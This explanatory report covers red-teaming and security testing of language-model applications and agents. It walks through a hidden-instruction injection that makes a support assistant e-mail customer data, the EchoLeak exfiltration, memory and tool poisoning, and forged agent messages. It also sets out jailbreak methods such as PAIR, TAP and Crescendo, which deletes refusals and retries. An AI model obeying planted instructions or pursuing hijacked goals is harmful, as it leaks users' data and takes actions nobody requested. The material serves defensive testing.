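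Permission failures often start when a company copies its documents into an index without their access rules. A customer can then obtain someone else's ticket by asking an ordinary question. Querying the index directly, as OWASP recommends, would expose this more reliably than testing through the chat window, where the model might omit a forbidden ticket that a differently worded question would bring out. Direct queries also give more consistent results, because what the model reveals varies from one run to the next, whereas an access rule should give the same customer the same result every time.

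The embeddings are another target. OWASP has testers assume read access to the stored embeddings, as if they had stolen a backup, and try to reconstruct the original text. If they succeed, the shop has to protect its index as carefully as it protects the tickets.

### Agents

For agents, the AI Exchange uses four layers: the model's reasoning, the execution of tools, the infrastructure, and communication between agents.

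Attacks on the reasoning layer include goal hijacking, in which an attacker redirects the agent towards a different objective. LatticeFlow AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, lists prompt injection, deceptive tool results and forged messages from other agents as possible routes. Goal hijacking can do more damage than a single bad answer because the agent may pursue the new objective through many steps. The shop's assistant might start work on one complaint and go on to look up dozens of orders. The evidence is a series of logged actions that serve the attacker's purpose and that the user never requested.

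At the tool layer, a suite must be able to expose unauthorised calls. Agents may have tools that users can't reach directly, so an attacker may gain new capabilities by working through the agent. PromptRiskDB's copy of the ATLAS entry on this technique recommends that tools inherit their permissions from the user or agent calling them. OWASP calls the underlying design fault "excessive agency", which Infosecurity Magazine traces to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. Code execution tools are especially dangerous. Auth0 warns that if an agent can write and run commands, an attacker may be able to take over the server.

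The tool gateway is the code that decides whether to carry out the model's calls. OWASP's handwritten calls test it without the model, because a call that the model declines to make never reaches the gateway and so can't test it. But testers also need to attack through the model, because some harmful calls are within the gateway's rules. For example, a gateway that blocks every refund above £50 would still allow a £40 refund for a parcel that arrived undamaged.

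An attack that poisons an agent's memory can outlast the session. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* distinguishes instructions that an attacker plants in an agent's stored memory from those that remain earlier in the same conversation. A tester can plant a false preference, end the session and start a new one. If the agent still acts on the false preference, its memory is poisoned, and the tester should check whether other users' sessions are affected.

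Now suppose the shop adds a second agent to approve refunds. An attacker could forge a message to it from the support assistant, or hijack the assistant and have it send the message. The tester tries to get the second agent to act on a forged or altered message. Authentication prevents forgery but doesn't stop a hijacked assistant from sending the message under its own name. *Critical AI Security Guidelines* describes a variation in which the attacker tampers with the gatekeeper itself, so that it approves responses it should block.

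OWASP also treats human approval as something to attack. A tester could put a suspicious refund in a long queue of routine ones, or mark it as urgent, and see whether staff notice. OWASP rates findings on agents by how much the agent can do unsupervised and whether the effect persists across sessions, can spread to other agents, and can be undone.

### Infrastructure

An agent's supply chain includes the tools that other people write for it. Many agents connect to these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between models and tools. In MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, an attacker alters a tool that the agent already uses, perhaps by adding hidden logic or changing the description that the model reads when deciding how to use the tool. MITRE's *Poisoned AI Agent Tool* covers tools that were already malicious when the user installed or connected to them. Testers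 can compare each tool with its approved version and substitute a harmless altered copy to see whether anything detects the change.

A stolen credential lets an attacker bypass the model. If a tester finds the key to the shop's payment service in a log, one harmless request within the agreed scope can show whether the key still works. The report should also state what the key allows, because one that only gives access to exchange rates is much less dangerous than one that lets an attacker issue refunds.

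Resource exhaustion used to mean flooding a server until it stopped responding, but with a language model, a modest number of requests can run up a large bill instead, because some inputs trigger long reasoning or a chain of tool calls. Suppose an ordinary message costs 1p and a crafted one costs 50p. A limit of 1,000 messages a day would cap the cost of ordinary messages at £10 but allow £500 of crafted ones. Invicti says that OWASP now recommends token-based controls, with spending caps and automatic cut-offs. A tester can establish the flaw without exhausting the budget by measuring the cost of a few requests and checking whether the cap works.

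### What the published lists cover

OWASP keeps two lists of ten risks, one for applications built on language models and another for agents. The current edition of the list for applications, OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), came out in August 2026. SC Media reports that the risks are, from first to last, prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, supply-chain risks, poisoned data or models, unbounded consumption (the exhaustion of resources), misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and unsafe handling of output.

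The December 2025 list for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), covers goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, supply chains, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents, which can occur without an attacker.

Together, the two lists cover most of what could go wrong with the shop's assistant, but neither has a separate entry for evasion, membership inference or inversion. Theft of a model by repeated queries falls under unbounded consumption, where a reader might not think to look. The categories also overlap. Sotiropoulos and colleagues put an incident involving the coding assistant Amazon Q under tool misuse. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* describes it as a compromise of a product with more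 than 950,000 installations, which sounds at least as much like a supply-chain failure.

The ranking of the language-model list needs some caution because, according to Invicti, practitioners' votes made up three-quarters of the weighting and incident data only a quarter. OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and found enough detail to classify 6,639. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to defenders' efforts to stop it, which leave fewer clean exploits to record. That may be right, but the databases may also record such attacks poorly, as the missing CVE entry for the Cylance bypass suggests. Incident counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

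Misinformation, by contrast, ranked low in the vote but high in the incident data. According to Invicti, this is because a model's wrong answer can now trigger a wrong action in another system. It would be a mistake to leave misinformation out of a security suite for an agent that issues refunds just because no attacker is needed.

The *AI Testing Guide* from OWASP (2025) turns risks into test procedures. The OWASP repository contains 32 of them: 14 for the application, 7 for the model, 6 for infrastructure and 5 for data. Secondary pages give different totals, such as 44 on skills.cat. The guide's tests for evasion, membership inference, inversion and model extraction fill a gap left by the top tens. The guide also goes beyond security, with tests for bias and over-reliance on AI. But none of the test titles mentions poisoned agent memory or communication between agents, so a suite based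 only on the guide could miss both.

ATLAS groups attack techniques by the attacker's purpose at each stage, such as running malicious code, which makes it useful for describing an attack that passes through several layers. It also labels each technique by how much evidence there is for it. The label "feasible" means that the technique has worked in research or an academic setting, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The catalogue changes quickly. Version 5.0.0 had 66 techniques, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counted 84 in version 5.1.0, from November 2025. MITRE reported in May 2026 that its Secure AI programme had helped add more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. A vendor who claims that a suite covers ATLAS should therefore specify the version.

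*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's AI 100-2 taxonomy, provides definitions that testers and researchers can share and classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. The OECD summary lists evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks for predictive AI. For generative AI, it adds supply-chain attacks, direct and indirect prompt injection, misuse and the security of agents. The taxonomy also discusses the limits of known defences, which could help a tester decide what to recommend. OWASP's guide is a better starting point for a set of test cases.

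### One injection, followed through the assistant

Suppose an attacker opens a ticket about a broken kettle and includes hidden text with an instruction to send the current customer's order details to an outside e-mail address. A week later, another customer reports a broken kettle, and the retrieval step fetches the attacker's ticket because it is similar. The model follows the hidden instruction, looks up this customer's order and calls the e-mail tool, while the customer sees an ordinary reply about kettles.

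At ingestion, the ticket system should remove invisible text and record that the content came from a customer. This would stop the attack as described, but not one that used visible instructions. The retriever should then refuse to fetch one customer's ticket for another customer, which would stop both versions. This wouldn't help if the attacker had edited a help page, because all customers are allowed to read those.

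The application should label the ticket as outside content when it assembles the prompt, and the model should treat the ticket only as information, but neither control is reliable. The rule that David C approves of would be stronger, because the assistant would drop to the attacker's privileges while reading his ticket and couldn't look up the second customer's order. Without that rule, an ordinary permission check would allow the look-up, since the second customer is logged in and is allowed to see the order.

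The tool gateway should reject the e-mail because the address doesn't match the one on the customer's account. This check works even if the attacker has fooled the model. If a second agent reviews outgoing messages, it should check the account record itself instead of relying on the first agent's explanation. At the infrastructure layer, the mail service should limit where the assistant can send messages and alert staff to rejected attempts.

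A tester who runs the whole attack and sees no e-mail has shown only that at least one control worked. If the retriever stopped the attack, the gateway remains untested, and an attack through a help page might succeed. The suite should therefore test each control separately. The 2026 list recommends designing the system so that, in a phrase Invicti quotes, "nothing important breaks" when somebody fools the model.

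EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed a similar attack. Copilot answers questions using a person's e-mail and company documents. An outsider could send an e-mail containing hidden instructions, which Copilot might retrieve later when the recipient asked an ordinary question. Copilot could then put private data into a web address in its reply, and the recipient's software would load that address without a click from the recipient, sending the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in 2025.

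Sotiropoulos and colleagues classify the EchoLeak attack as goal hijacking, but it also depended on retrieval that mixed an outsider's message with internal documents and on unsafe handling of output. A scorer that examined only the visible reply could have missed the theft, because the evidence was in the network traffic.

### What a conventional scanner would find

Conventional scanners work best on the infrastructure, where they can match an outdated library to a known flaw or recognise the format of an access key. They can also find errors in the web pages and interfaces around a model. They are much weaker when the attack is written in ordinary language, or when the damage depends on what the model does several steps later. In the table, "partly" means a scanner may find a related fault in the conventional software but would probably miss the attack path through the model.

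| Class | Layer | Evidence that the flaw is present | Would a conventional scanner find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Model | A usable answer to a request that the model should refuse | No |
| Evasion | Model or guardrail | Two inputs with the same meaning, only one of them blocked | No |
| Training data extraction | Model | Output that matches a real training record or a planted string | No |
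| Membership inference | Model | Members told apart from similar non-members better than by chance | No |
| Model inversion | Model | A reconstruction closer to the real record than a guess would be | No |
| Model theft | Model and its storage | A copy that agrees with the original on new inputs, or access to the model's files | Partly: exposed files |
| Poisoning and backdoors | Model and training data | Changed behaviour on a test set, or only when a trigger is present | No |
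| Direct prompt injection | Application | A result that the user's own permissions don't allow | No |
| Indirect prompt injection | Application and retrieval | The effect of a planted instruction in a reply or tool call | No |
| Disclosure of sensitive data | Application | A planted record that appears in another user's session | Partly: data on exposed pages |
| Unsafe handling of output | Application | A harmless script that runs, or a request that reaches the tester's server | Partly: faults in the web page |
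| Poisoned documents | Retrieval | Answers that change after the tester adds a document | No |
| Retrieval across permissions | Retrieval | A forbidden document returned by the index, whatever the model does with it | Partly: an index open to everyone |
| Goal hijacking | Agent | Logged actions that serve the attacker's aim | No |
| Unauthorised tool calls | Agent | A forbidden call that the gateway carries out | Partly: missing checks on the interface |
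| Poisoned memory | Agent | A planted instruction that still works in a new session | No |
| Abuse of trust between agents | Agent | An agent that acts on a forged or altered message | Partly: missing authentication |
| Supply-chain compromise | Infrastructure | A component that differs from its approved version or has a known flaw | Often for known flaws, rarely for new tampering |
| Exposed credentials | Infrastructure | A key that works for one harmless, authorised request | Often |
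| Exhaustion of resources | Infrastructure | A cheap request with a high cost, and no cap that stops it | Partly: missing limits on requests |

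## What did the Oxford suite of 2025 test, and what did it show?

*Collaborative penetration testing suite for emerging generative AI algorithms* (Radanliev, 2025) proposes a suite that relies mostly on conventional scanners, which miss most of the flaws specific to generative AI. The paper appeared in *Applied Intelligence* in October 2025. Radanliev, its only author, works in Oxford's computer science department, which supplied the computers for the tests. He wanted to protect generative AI against attacks such as model inversion, data poisoning and adversarial inputs, and against future quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption.

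### The five components

The suite's first component combines dynamic and static application security testing (DAST and SAST). ZAP, a web scanner, crawls a running website and tries known attacks such as SQL injection and cross-site scripting. Testers use Burp Suite to test manually, for example by sending malformed input or guessing passwords. SonarQube checks the source code whenever a developer submits a change, and Fortify analyses it in more depth for problems such as poor error handling and possible backdoors. Here, a backdoor is a hidden way in through the code, not a behaviour that an attacker has trained into a model.

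The second component is IAST, which uses Contrast Assess. The tool reports passwords written into the code, weak encryption and unchecked inputs. Like the SAST tools, it runs in the developers' continuous integration pipeline, which builds and checks the software automatically as the code changes.

The third is a log of each flaw the testers find, each repair and each change to the system. It is kept on Hyperledger Fabric, a permissioned blockchain (a shared ledger that only approved members can join).

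The fourth is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Radanliev lists lattice-based cryptography and Ring Learning With Errors (RLWE) as separate protocols, though RLWE is itself a lattice-based method. He uses the first mainly for stored data and the second for data in transit.

In the fifth component, AI models generate simulated attacks, including phishing e-mails, inputs altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer, and hypothetical attempts by a quantum computer to decrypt data.

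| Component | What it examines or protects | Test or defence? | Main reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAST | Running web applications | Test | 53 flaws in five applications |
| SAST | Source code | Test | 112 flaws |
| IAST | Application code as it runs | Test | 87 flaws in six months |
| Blockchain log | Records of the testing | Neither: it keeps the evidence | 500 entries in six months |
| Quantum-resistant encryption | Stored data, connections and log-ins | Defence | No successful decryption in simulations |
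| Simulated phishing | E-mail filters and perhaps staff | Test | 65% success |
| Simulated adversarial inputs | Machine-learning models, apparently classifiers | Test | 40% success |

### What Radanliev means by "collaborative"

Radanliev presents the suite as a way to put into practice the aims of the Coalition for Secure AI, which promotes joint work and common standards in AI security. The collaboration he describes is mostly between disciplines. Developers, security analysts and researchers use the same tools, receive results in a common format and decide together what to fix first. The blockchain is meant to give everyone involved a record they can trust. He also recommends workshops for specialists in AI, cybersecurity and quantum computing, partly to help them comply with data protection law and security standards.

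Radanliev doesn't test whether any of this helps. The paper includes no comparison of a mixed team with separate ones, and doesn't give the number of organisations that took part. The results therefore concern the tools, and would look the same if one team had run them all.

### What the scanners found

DAST found 53 flaws: 10 SQL injection points, 15 cases of cross-site scripting, 8 of cross-site request forgery (in which an attacker makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend) and 20 other problems, such as configuration errors and weak log-ins. SAST found 30 insecure coding practices, 20 logic errors and 62 potential backdoors. IAST found 25 cases of insecure data handling, 18 weaknesses in access control and 44 encryption flaws.

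These are all flaws in ordinary software. Radanliev says he tested both web applications and generative AI systems, but he doesn't say whether any of the five applications in the DAST results contained a generative model. He also doesn't say how many of the 62 potential backdoors were false alarms.

An AI application still needs this kind of testing. If the shop's code pasted the model's order number into an SQL command, SAST could find the unsafe command in the source code, and IAST could detect the number reaching the database. Running these tools after every code change is better than waiting for an annual test. But an update to the rented model wouldn't change the shop's code, so it wouldn't trigger the pipeline.

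None of the scanner results shows whether the assistant would obey an instruction hidden in a customer's ticket.

### Simulated attacks and the one result on prompt injection

The simulated attacks come closer to testing AI, but the phishing result is mainly about AI as the attacker's tool. Radanliev reports that 65% of the AI-generated phishing attacks succeeded. He says in one place that they got past traditional e-mail filters, and concludes in another that users need more awareness. A message can pass a filter without fooling anyone, so the 65% could be the share that passed the filters or the share that fooled users.

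The adversarial inputs did target models, and small changes to the input caused wrong predictions or classifications in 40% of attempts. This is evasion, which could matter for the shop if one of its guardrails is a classifier, but it doesn't show that an attacker could make a generative model leak data or issue a refund. Radanliev doesn't identify the models or give the number of attempts, so 40% could mean two successes in five or 400 in 1,000, and the second would be much stronger evidence.

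The paper's only result on prompt injection comes from a three-month pilot at an unnamed financial firm that used generative models to forecast markets and write reports. The suite found more than 140 vulnerabilities there. According to Radanliev, the AI-driven simulations also revealed five previously undetected attack paths "involving prompt injection in forecasting LLMs and manipulated training datasets". In response, the firm changed its risk modelling and added adversarial training, which trains a model on examples of attacks.

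This is the most relevant finding for anyone who wants to test a generative system, but the paper covers it in one sentence. Radanliev doesn't say how many of the five paths involved prompt injection, how often each one worked or what an attacker would have gained. An injection that spoils the wording of a report is much less serious than one that changes a forecast the firm trades on.

He also says that standard toolkits don't yet account for prompt injection. He compares his suite with PTES, NIST's handbook and OWASP's testing guide, all of which he describes as focused on conventional threats. He doesn't compare it with tools built for generative models, such as Microsoft's PyRIT, so the paper can't show that his suite finds more than those tools do.

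The simulations appear to have worked less well on larger systems. Detection rates for adversarial attacks fell by 20% in large generative AI deployments, a drop that Radanliev links to the computing resources the simulations need.

### Figures that don't agree

According to the abstract, the suite identified and fixed over 300 vulnerabilities, but the counts from DAST, SAST and IAST add up to 252. In a results table, the 300 are attributed to DAST and SAST alone, within the first 30 days, although these two together found 165. The pilot's 140 don't explain the figure either, because adding them to the 252 would give almost 400.

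The number of repairs also appears to be lower than stated in the abstract. Radanliev puts the cost of DAST and SAST at $130,000, or $1,000 per resolved flaw, which implies 130 repairs. For IAST, the figures are $103,000 and $1,471, which imply another 70, for a total of about 200 repairs for the 252 flaws.

The abstract also claims a 70% reduction in high-severity issues within two weeks, but in the detailed DAST results, 70% is the share of all issues that developers resolved in that time. Developers could reach 70% by fixing 37 of the 53 flaws and still leave all 10 SQL injection points open. The paper reports slower improvement for SAST, with high-severity flaws down 50% over three months.

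The severity ratings can't settle the question. In the copy that Radanliev posted online later in October, the DAST table lists 10 critical, 15 high, 8 medium and 20 low-severity flaws. These numbers match, in order, the counts for SQL injection, cross-site scripting, request forgery and other problems. The SAST and IAST tables repeat their counts in the same way. It seems more likely that someone copied the counts into the wrong columns than that Radanliev gave every flaw of one type the same severity. That would make all 30 insecure coding practices critical and all 62 potential backdoors only medium.

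The table of simulated attacks gives a total of 3 attacks, but lists 65 for phishing, 40 for adversarial inputs and 0 for quantum decryption. Most likely, there were three types of attack and the other numbers are success rates. But the paper's summary table, which also gives a total of 3, lists 105 critical or high-severity issues for the simulations, and the journal article repeats the 105 in its text. That figure is the sum of 65 and 40, which isn't a number of vulnerabilities if those are percentages.

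This mistake affects the cost per vulnerability. The simulations cost $138,000, and Radanliev gives a cost of $46,000 per vulnerability, which is the total divided by three. Elsewhere he says they found 20 vulnerabilities that traditional methods had missed, which would make the cost $6,900 each. He recommends using the simulations selectively because of their cost, so a reader who trusts the $46,000 might cut back on the only component that attacks models.

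The blockchain log, by contrast, looks too cheap. The paper calls it the most economical component, at $430 per vulnerability detected, although its total cost of $215,000 was the highest. The $430 figure is that total divided by all 500 log entries, but only 200 entries recorded detections, while 150 recorded repairs and 150 recorded system changes. A log also doesn't detect vulnerabilities itself. The summary table lists 350 of the entries as critical or high-severity issues, which matches the number of detections plus repairs. The abstract's claim that 90% of "blockchain-logged vulnerabilities" were resolved seems to come from the same confusion, because the cost figures imply 450 resolutions from a log with only 200 detections.

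Quantum-resistant encryption gets similar treatment. Radanliev installed it in 260 places, and the summary table counts these as 260 issues.

Radanliev estimated the costs from comparable deployments and vendors' licence prices. He says that ten experts from Cisco validated the cost analysis and that he refined it after feedback at two security events. This feedback may have improved the estimates, but the cost per vulnerability is still calculated from the wrong quantities.

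The paper links to a repository of code snippets and configuration files but states that all the data are in the article, so readers have no raw results to resolve the contradictions. The separate counts from DAST, SAST and IAST are the most credible figures, since each set adds up and these tools commonly find such flaws. The totals in the abstract aren't reliable enough to quote as evidence that the suite works.

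### Does quantum-resistant encryption belong in the suite?

Penetration testers could look for connections that rely on RSA, a widely used encryption method that a large enough quantum computer could break, and recommend replacing it. Replacing RSA is worthwhile for data that must stay secret for many years, because an eavesdropper could store the encrypted data now and decrypt it later. In the pilot, the firm replaced RSA on connections between its internal services.

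Installing the new encryption is a defence, however, and it doesn't fix the model's weaknesses. The shop's application has to decrypt a customer's order before the model can read it. If a prompt injection then gets the model to e-mail the order to an attacker, even strong encryption won't protect it.

Radanliev reports that the encryption withstood 100% of the simulated quantum attacks, but he gives no key sizes and doesn't describe the simulated computer. The quantum threat he discusses most is Shor's algorithm, which breaks RSA by factorising large numbers. Lattice-based methods don't rely on the difficulty of factorising, so if he simulated this attack, it would have failed whether or not he had installed the encryption correctly. He also reports "critical gaps in key exchange mechanisms" under simulated quantum threats. Those gaps may have been in older protocols, but the paper doesn't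 make this clear.

### Would an ordinary signed log serve as well?

The blockchain log is the component most closely tied to collaboration. Suppose the shop, an outside testing firm and the model's provider test the assistant together, and a customer's data leaks a month later. The shop might claim the testers never reported the flaw, while the testers insist they did. If the shop kept the only log, the others would have reason to doubt it.

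A blockchain makes tampering visible by linking its records. Each block of entries includes a hash, a short code calculated from the previous block's contents. Changing an old entry changes its block's hash, so the later blocks no longer match. Several members hold copies, so a rewritten copy won't match the others.

An ordinary log can use the same technique. The testing firm could sign each entry with a private key, include the previous entry's hash and send the latest hash to the shop and the provider every day. If the firm later altered an entry, the hashes that the others had saved would expose the change. Radanliev doesn't consider this option. He compares his ledger with the ELK Stack, a common set of tools for collecting and searching logs, which he says would need substantial customisation to provide a similar audit trail.

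A blockchain has an advantage over a signed log when several organisations need to write to the log but don't trust each other to run it. The keeper of a signed log could refuse or delay an entry it disliked. A blockchain lets the members agree on which entries to accept and in what order, provided that different organisations run the nodes, the computers that maintain the ledger. If one organisation controls all the nodes, it can change an entry and rebuild the whole chain, so the others have to trust it again. Radanliev doesn't say who ran the nodes in his tests.

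He describes the log as 100% tamper-proof, but he doesn't report any attempt to tamper with it. He also says it captured all security events, yet it contains 200 detections, fewer than the 252 flaws the scanners found. In another table, its "logging efficiency" falls from 100% to 87% as the amount of data grows. If that means the log lost entries, it would be a serious fault, because the log is meant to serve as evidence.

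Neither kind of log can guarantee that an entry was true when it was written. A tester who leaves out a failed test, or marks an unfixed flaw as fixed, creates a false record that nobody can secretly correct. Sharing the log is also risky, because it may describe flaws that an attacker could still exploit. With either kind of log, the parties could reduce this risk by sharing only the hashes and keeping the details private.

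For the shop and one testing firm, a signed log would probably be enough, with each keeping a copy of the hashes. A blockchain is easier to justify for a group of banks that test a shared AI service and don't want any one bank, or the service's provider, to control the record.

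## How do automated suites work?

Radanliev's suite left most of the testing to scanners for ordinary software. Other developers have built tools for generative models. These tools send attacks to a target, score the replies and keep a record. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) lists the open-source tools garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo among the most widely adopted.

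### The parts of a suite

The tools use different vocabularies but have much the same six parts:

- The connection to the target sends messages and collects replies.
- The store of test inputs holds finished messages, or goals such as obtaining another customer's address.
- Transforms change an input's form, for example by translating it.
- The attack strategy decides what to send next and when to give up.
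- The scorer decides whether an attempt succeeded.
- The record keeps every message, reply and score, so that testers can write a report and repeat the test.

The parts work together in a loop:

```
for each goal in test_inputs:
    for each transform in transforms:
        repeat for the chosen number of runs:
            reset the target
            message = strategy.first_message(goal)
            until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out:
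                reply, tool_calls = target.send(transform(message))
                score = scorer(goal, reply, tool_calls)
                record(message, transform, reply, tool_calls, score)
                message = strategy.next_message(reply, score)
write the report from the record
```

The numbers multiply quickly. With 100 goals, five transforms and ten runs, the suite makes 5,000 attempts, and each attempt may take many messages.

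What a test covers depends on where the tester connects to the system. If the shop's tester connects directly to the rented model, the attacks bypass the operator's instructions, the retrieval step and the guardrails. Connecting through the chat interface includes all three in the test. The project page for Microsoft's *PyRIT* lists several ways to reach a complete application, including one that operates a web browser as a customer would.

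According to Dheekonda and colleagues, transforms are useful because most safety training uses English text in ordinary formatting. A model may refuse a request in English but comply in a language that its safety training barely covered. Some transforms follow a fixed rule, such as replacing letters with a code, so they are fast and always give the same result. Others use a language model to translate or reword the input, which produces more natural text but is slower and less repeatable.

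An encoded attack works only if the target can decode it. In an old example from NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, ChatGPT was much more susceptible to encoded attacks than an earlier GPT-3 model. The earlier model may have been unable to read most of the messages.

The simplest scorers search the reply for a pattern. Others are classifiers or language models that grade the reply as a yes or no or on a scale. For the shop's assistant, the most useful scorer would read the log of tool calls, which shows whether the assistant issued a refund. If the strategy uses the score to revise its messages, a poor scorer can misdirect the attack as well as distort the final figure.

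### Replay, search and escalation

A replay sends a fixed set of messages, each in a new conversation, regardless of the replies. Because the inputs are the same each time, it suits a shop checking whether an update to its rented model has reopened an old weakness. But developers can train a model to refuse published attacks, or a guardrail to recognise them, so a model that passes may still be vulnerable to the same attack in different words.

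Some suites search for a successful attack by using the target's replies to improve each attempt. In Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), an attacking model receives the goal and writes a message. The suite sends the message to the target, scores the reply, and gives the reply and score to the attacking model, which writes a revised message. This continues until the attack succeeds or reaches a set limit on attempts. PAIR doesn't need access to the target's internals, so testers can use it on a model they can access only through an API.

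Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) explores several revisions at once. If the attacking model writes three messages, then three revisions of each, and so on for four rounds, it produces 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 messages. If the suite keeps only the three most promising messages after each round, the total falls to 30. The suite can also discard revisions that have drifted from the goal before sending them. Pruning saves money, but it may discard an attack that would have worked after one more revision. A related method, Graph of Attacks with Pruning (GAP), connects the branches so that the attacking model can use what worked in one branch to revise messages in another.

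Testers who have a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, can search more directly by calculating which small changes to an input would push the output towards the one they want. Without the parameters, they may be able to build a substitute. OWASP gives the example of a model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The testers can't get its parameters, and a search using only its outputs finds nothing harmful, so they train their own model on a database of horses with known ages and work out altered photographs that fool it. Some of these also fool the original model, and one would cause unacceptable harm, so the original fails the test. A tester could try the same approach on a fraud filter or a guardrail.

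An escalating conversation starts with a harmless question and gradually moves towards the goal. In Crescendo, a common version, the attacking model reads each reply and writes a message that follows naturally from it. If the target refuses, the suite can delete the refusal from the conversation and try a smaller step. Crescendo relies on what the target has already said, whereas PAIR and TAP usually start a new conversation for each attempt.

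A tester can easily delete a refusal from the conversation when they send the model the whole history each time, as many rented models require. The shop's application stores the history itself, so a customer who gets a refusal may have to start again. A success rate measured on the model without the application could therefore overstate what a customer could do.

The budget should depend on the attacker that the test imitates. OWASP says a search for evasion inputs should continue as long as the relevant attacker would be able and willing to. Few people would spend £500 attacking the shop's assistant to get a £50 refund, but someone who wanted the shop's customer database might.

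### garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo

The first papers on garak and PyRIT appeared in 2024, and both tools have changed a lot since then.

garak works like a vulnerability scanner, and NVIDIA compares it to nmap and Metasploit, two standard tools for testing networks. The user names a model and, by default, garak runs every probe it has. A probe is a group of attacks on one kind of weakness, and it specifies which detectors, garak's name for scorers, should judge the replies. garak requests ten replies to each message unless the user changes the setting, then reports how many were acceptable. A result of 840/840 means that all 840 replies passed, which at the default setting would cover only 84 messages.

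The probes cover jailbreaks, prompt injection, replayed training data, false claims and invisible characters, among other weaknesses. One checks whether a model recommends software packages that don't exist. An attacker could publish a malicious package under an invented name and wait for a programmer to follow the model's advice. Most of the listed probes send prepared attacks. One, which NVIDIA calls a prototype, uses an attacking model that reacts to the target. This probe uses a version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and tests only for toxic output.

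NVIDIA and outside contributors maintain garak, according to the project's website. It is free under the Apache 2.0 licence and had reached version 0.15.0 by June 2026. AppSec Santa, a directory of security tools, reports that version 0.14.1 added confidence intervals, which indicate how much a success rate might vary by chance.

PyRIT lets testers build their own attacks, including TAP and Crescendo, by combining its datasets, converters (transforms), attack strategies and scorers in Python. The current version also has a command-line scanner for repeatable tests and a graphical interface for exploring a system by hand.

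*Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), a joint project of the Cloud Security Alliance and OWASP's AI Exchange, praises PyRIT's adaptive conversations, scoring and logging. The evaluation used one scorer that gave a yes or no and another that graded replies from one to five. PyRIT didn't produce formal reports, so users had to make their own from its logs. It also had no official library of curated attacks.

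The evaluation came out in June 2026, and the library may have improved since. Rubin Lake's *PyRIT Assess*, a consultancy's review, reports that version 1.0.0 came out on 24 July and added techniques from garak. Microsoft has since released version 1.2.1. PyRIT also runs inside the AI Red Teaming Agent in Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for building AI applications. Microsoft (2025) announced in November 2025 that it was extending that service to agents as a public preview.

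Promptfoo is for developers who test an application as they build it. A developer writes a configuration file with the prompts, the provider (the connection to the model), the test cases and the assertions (conditions a reply must meet). The tests can run automatically whenever the code changes. Plugins generate attacks, and the tool grades the replies. Promptfoo can also test agents and retrieval systems, and check proposed code changes for security problems related to language models.

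Promptfoo can cache replies to save time, but a test run ten times may then get the same stored reply each time, which hides any variation between runs. OpenAI turns the cache off in its instructions for moving to Promptfoo from its own evaluation tool, OpenAI Evals.

Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded Promptfoo in 2024. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying the company and would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for workplace agents. Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI, according to the project's repository, and the code remains open source under the MIT licence. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo claim more than 350,000 users. Sacra, an investment research firm, says that the free version limits the number of red-teaming probes.

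| | garak | PyRIT | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Scanner with ready-made probes | Framework for building attacks, with a scanner and a graphical interface | Configuration files that run during development |
| Attack strategies | Mostly prepared attacks | Stored inputs, search and escalating conversations | Generated attacks and the developer's own test cases |
| Coverage | Mainly models, though it can connect to other systems over the web | Models and whole applications, but agents' actions need extra work | Models, agents and retrieval systems |
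| Scoring | Detectors chosen for each probe, with failure rates | Yes or no, scales, categories and custom scorers | Assertions and automatic grading |
| Maintainer | NVIDIA and contributors | Microsoft and contributors | OpenAI and contributors |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | MIT | MIT |

All three maintainers sell AI products that their own tools can test. The code is open, so outsiders can check whether a tool's tests favour its maintainer's products, but there is no guarantee that anyone will.

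The shop could reasonably use all three tools. Promptfoo could run after each code change, garak could check for known weaknesses when the provider updates the model, and PyRIT could carry out longer attacks on the whole assistant. *BlackIce* (2025) describes a toolkit that puts AI red-teaming tools in a Docker image, a packaged software environment, so that testers don't have to set up each one separately.

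### An agent that assembles the tests

Dheekonda and colleagues argue that testers spend more time building workflows from these parts than attacking their targets. Their May 2026 paper presents an AI agent that builds the workflows. All three work for Dreadnode, the security company that developed the agent.

The operator describes a goal in plain language. The agent chooses an attack strategy with suitable transforms and scorers, writes a Python script, runs it and uploads the results. The operator can then ask for a different attack without describing the target again. Testers can inspect and rerun the script, which makes the agent's work easier to check than a conversation alone would.

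Dreadnode's catalogue has more than 45 attacks, 450 transforms and 130 scorers. That gives more than 20,250 pairs of attack and transform for every goal, far more than anyone would want to run, so the agent's choices matter more than the size of the catalogue. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't formally compared those choices with an expert's.

In the case study, the agent attacked Llama 4 Scout, which Meta released in 2025. The test had 68 goals from Dreadnode's own datasets, on harmful content and on fairness and bias. The agent used TAP, GAP and Crescendo with five transform settings, one of which left the input unchanged. Another model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the replies. The agent ran 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials, in about three hours without anyone writing code.

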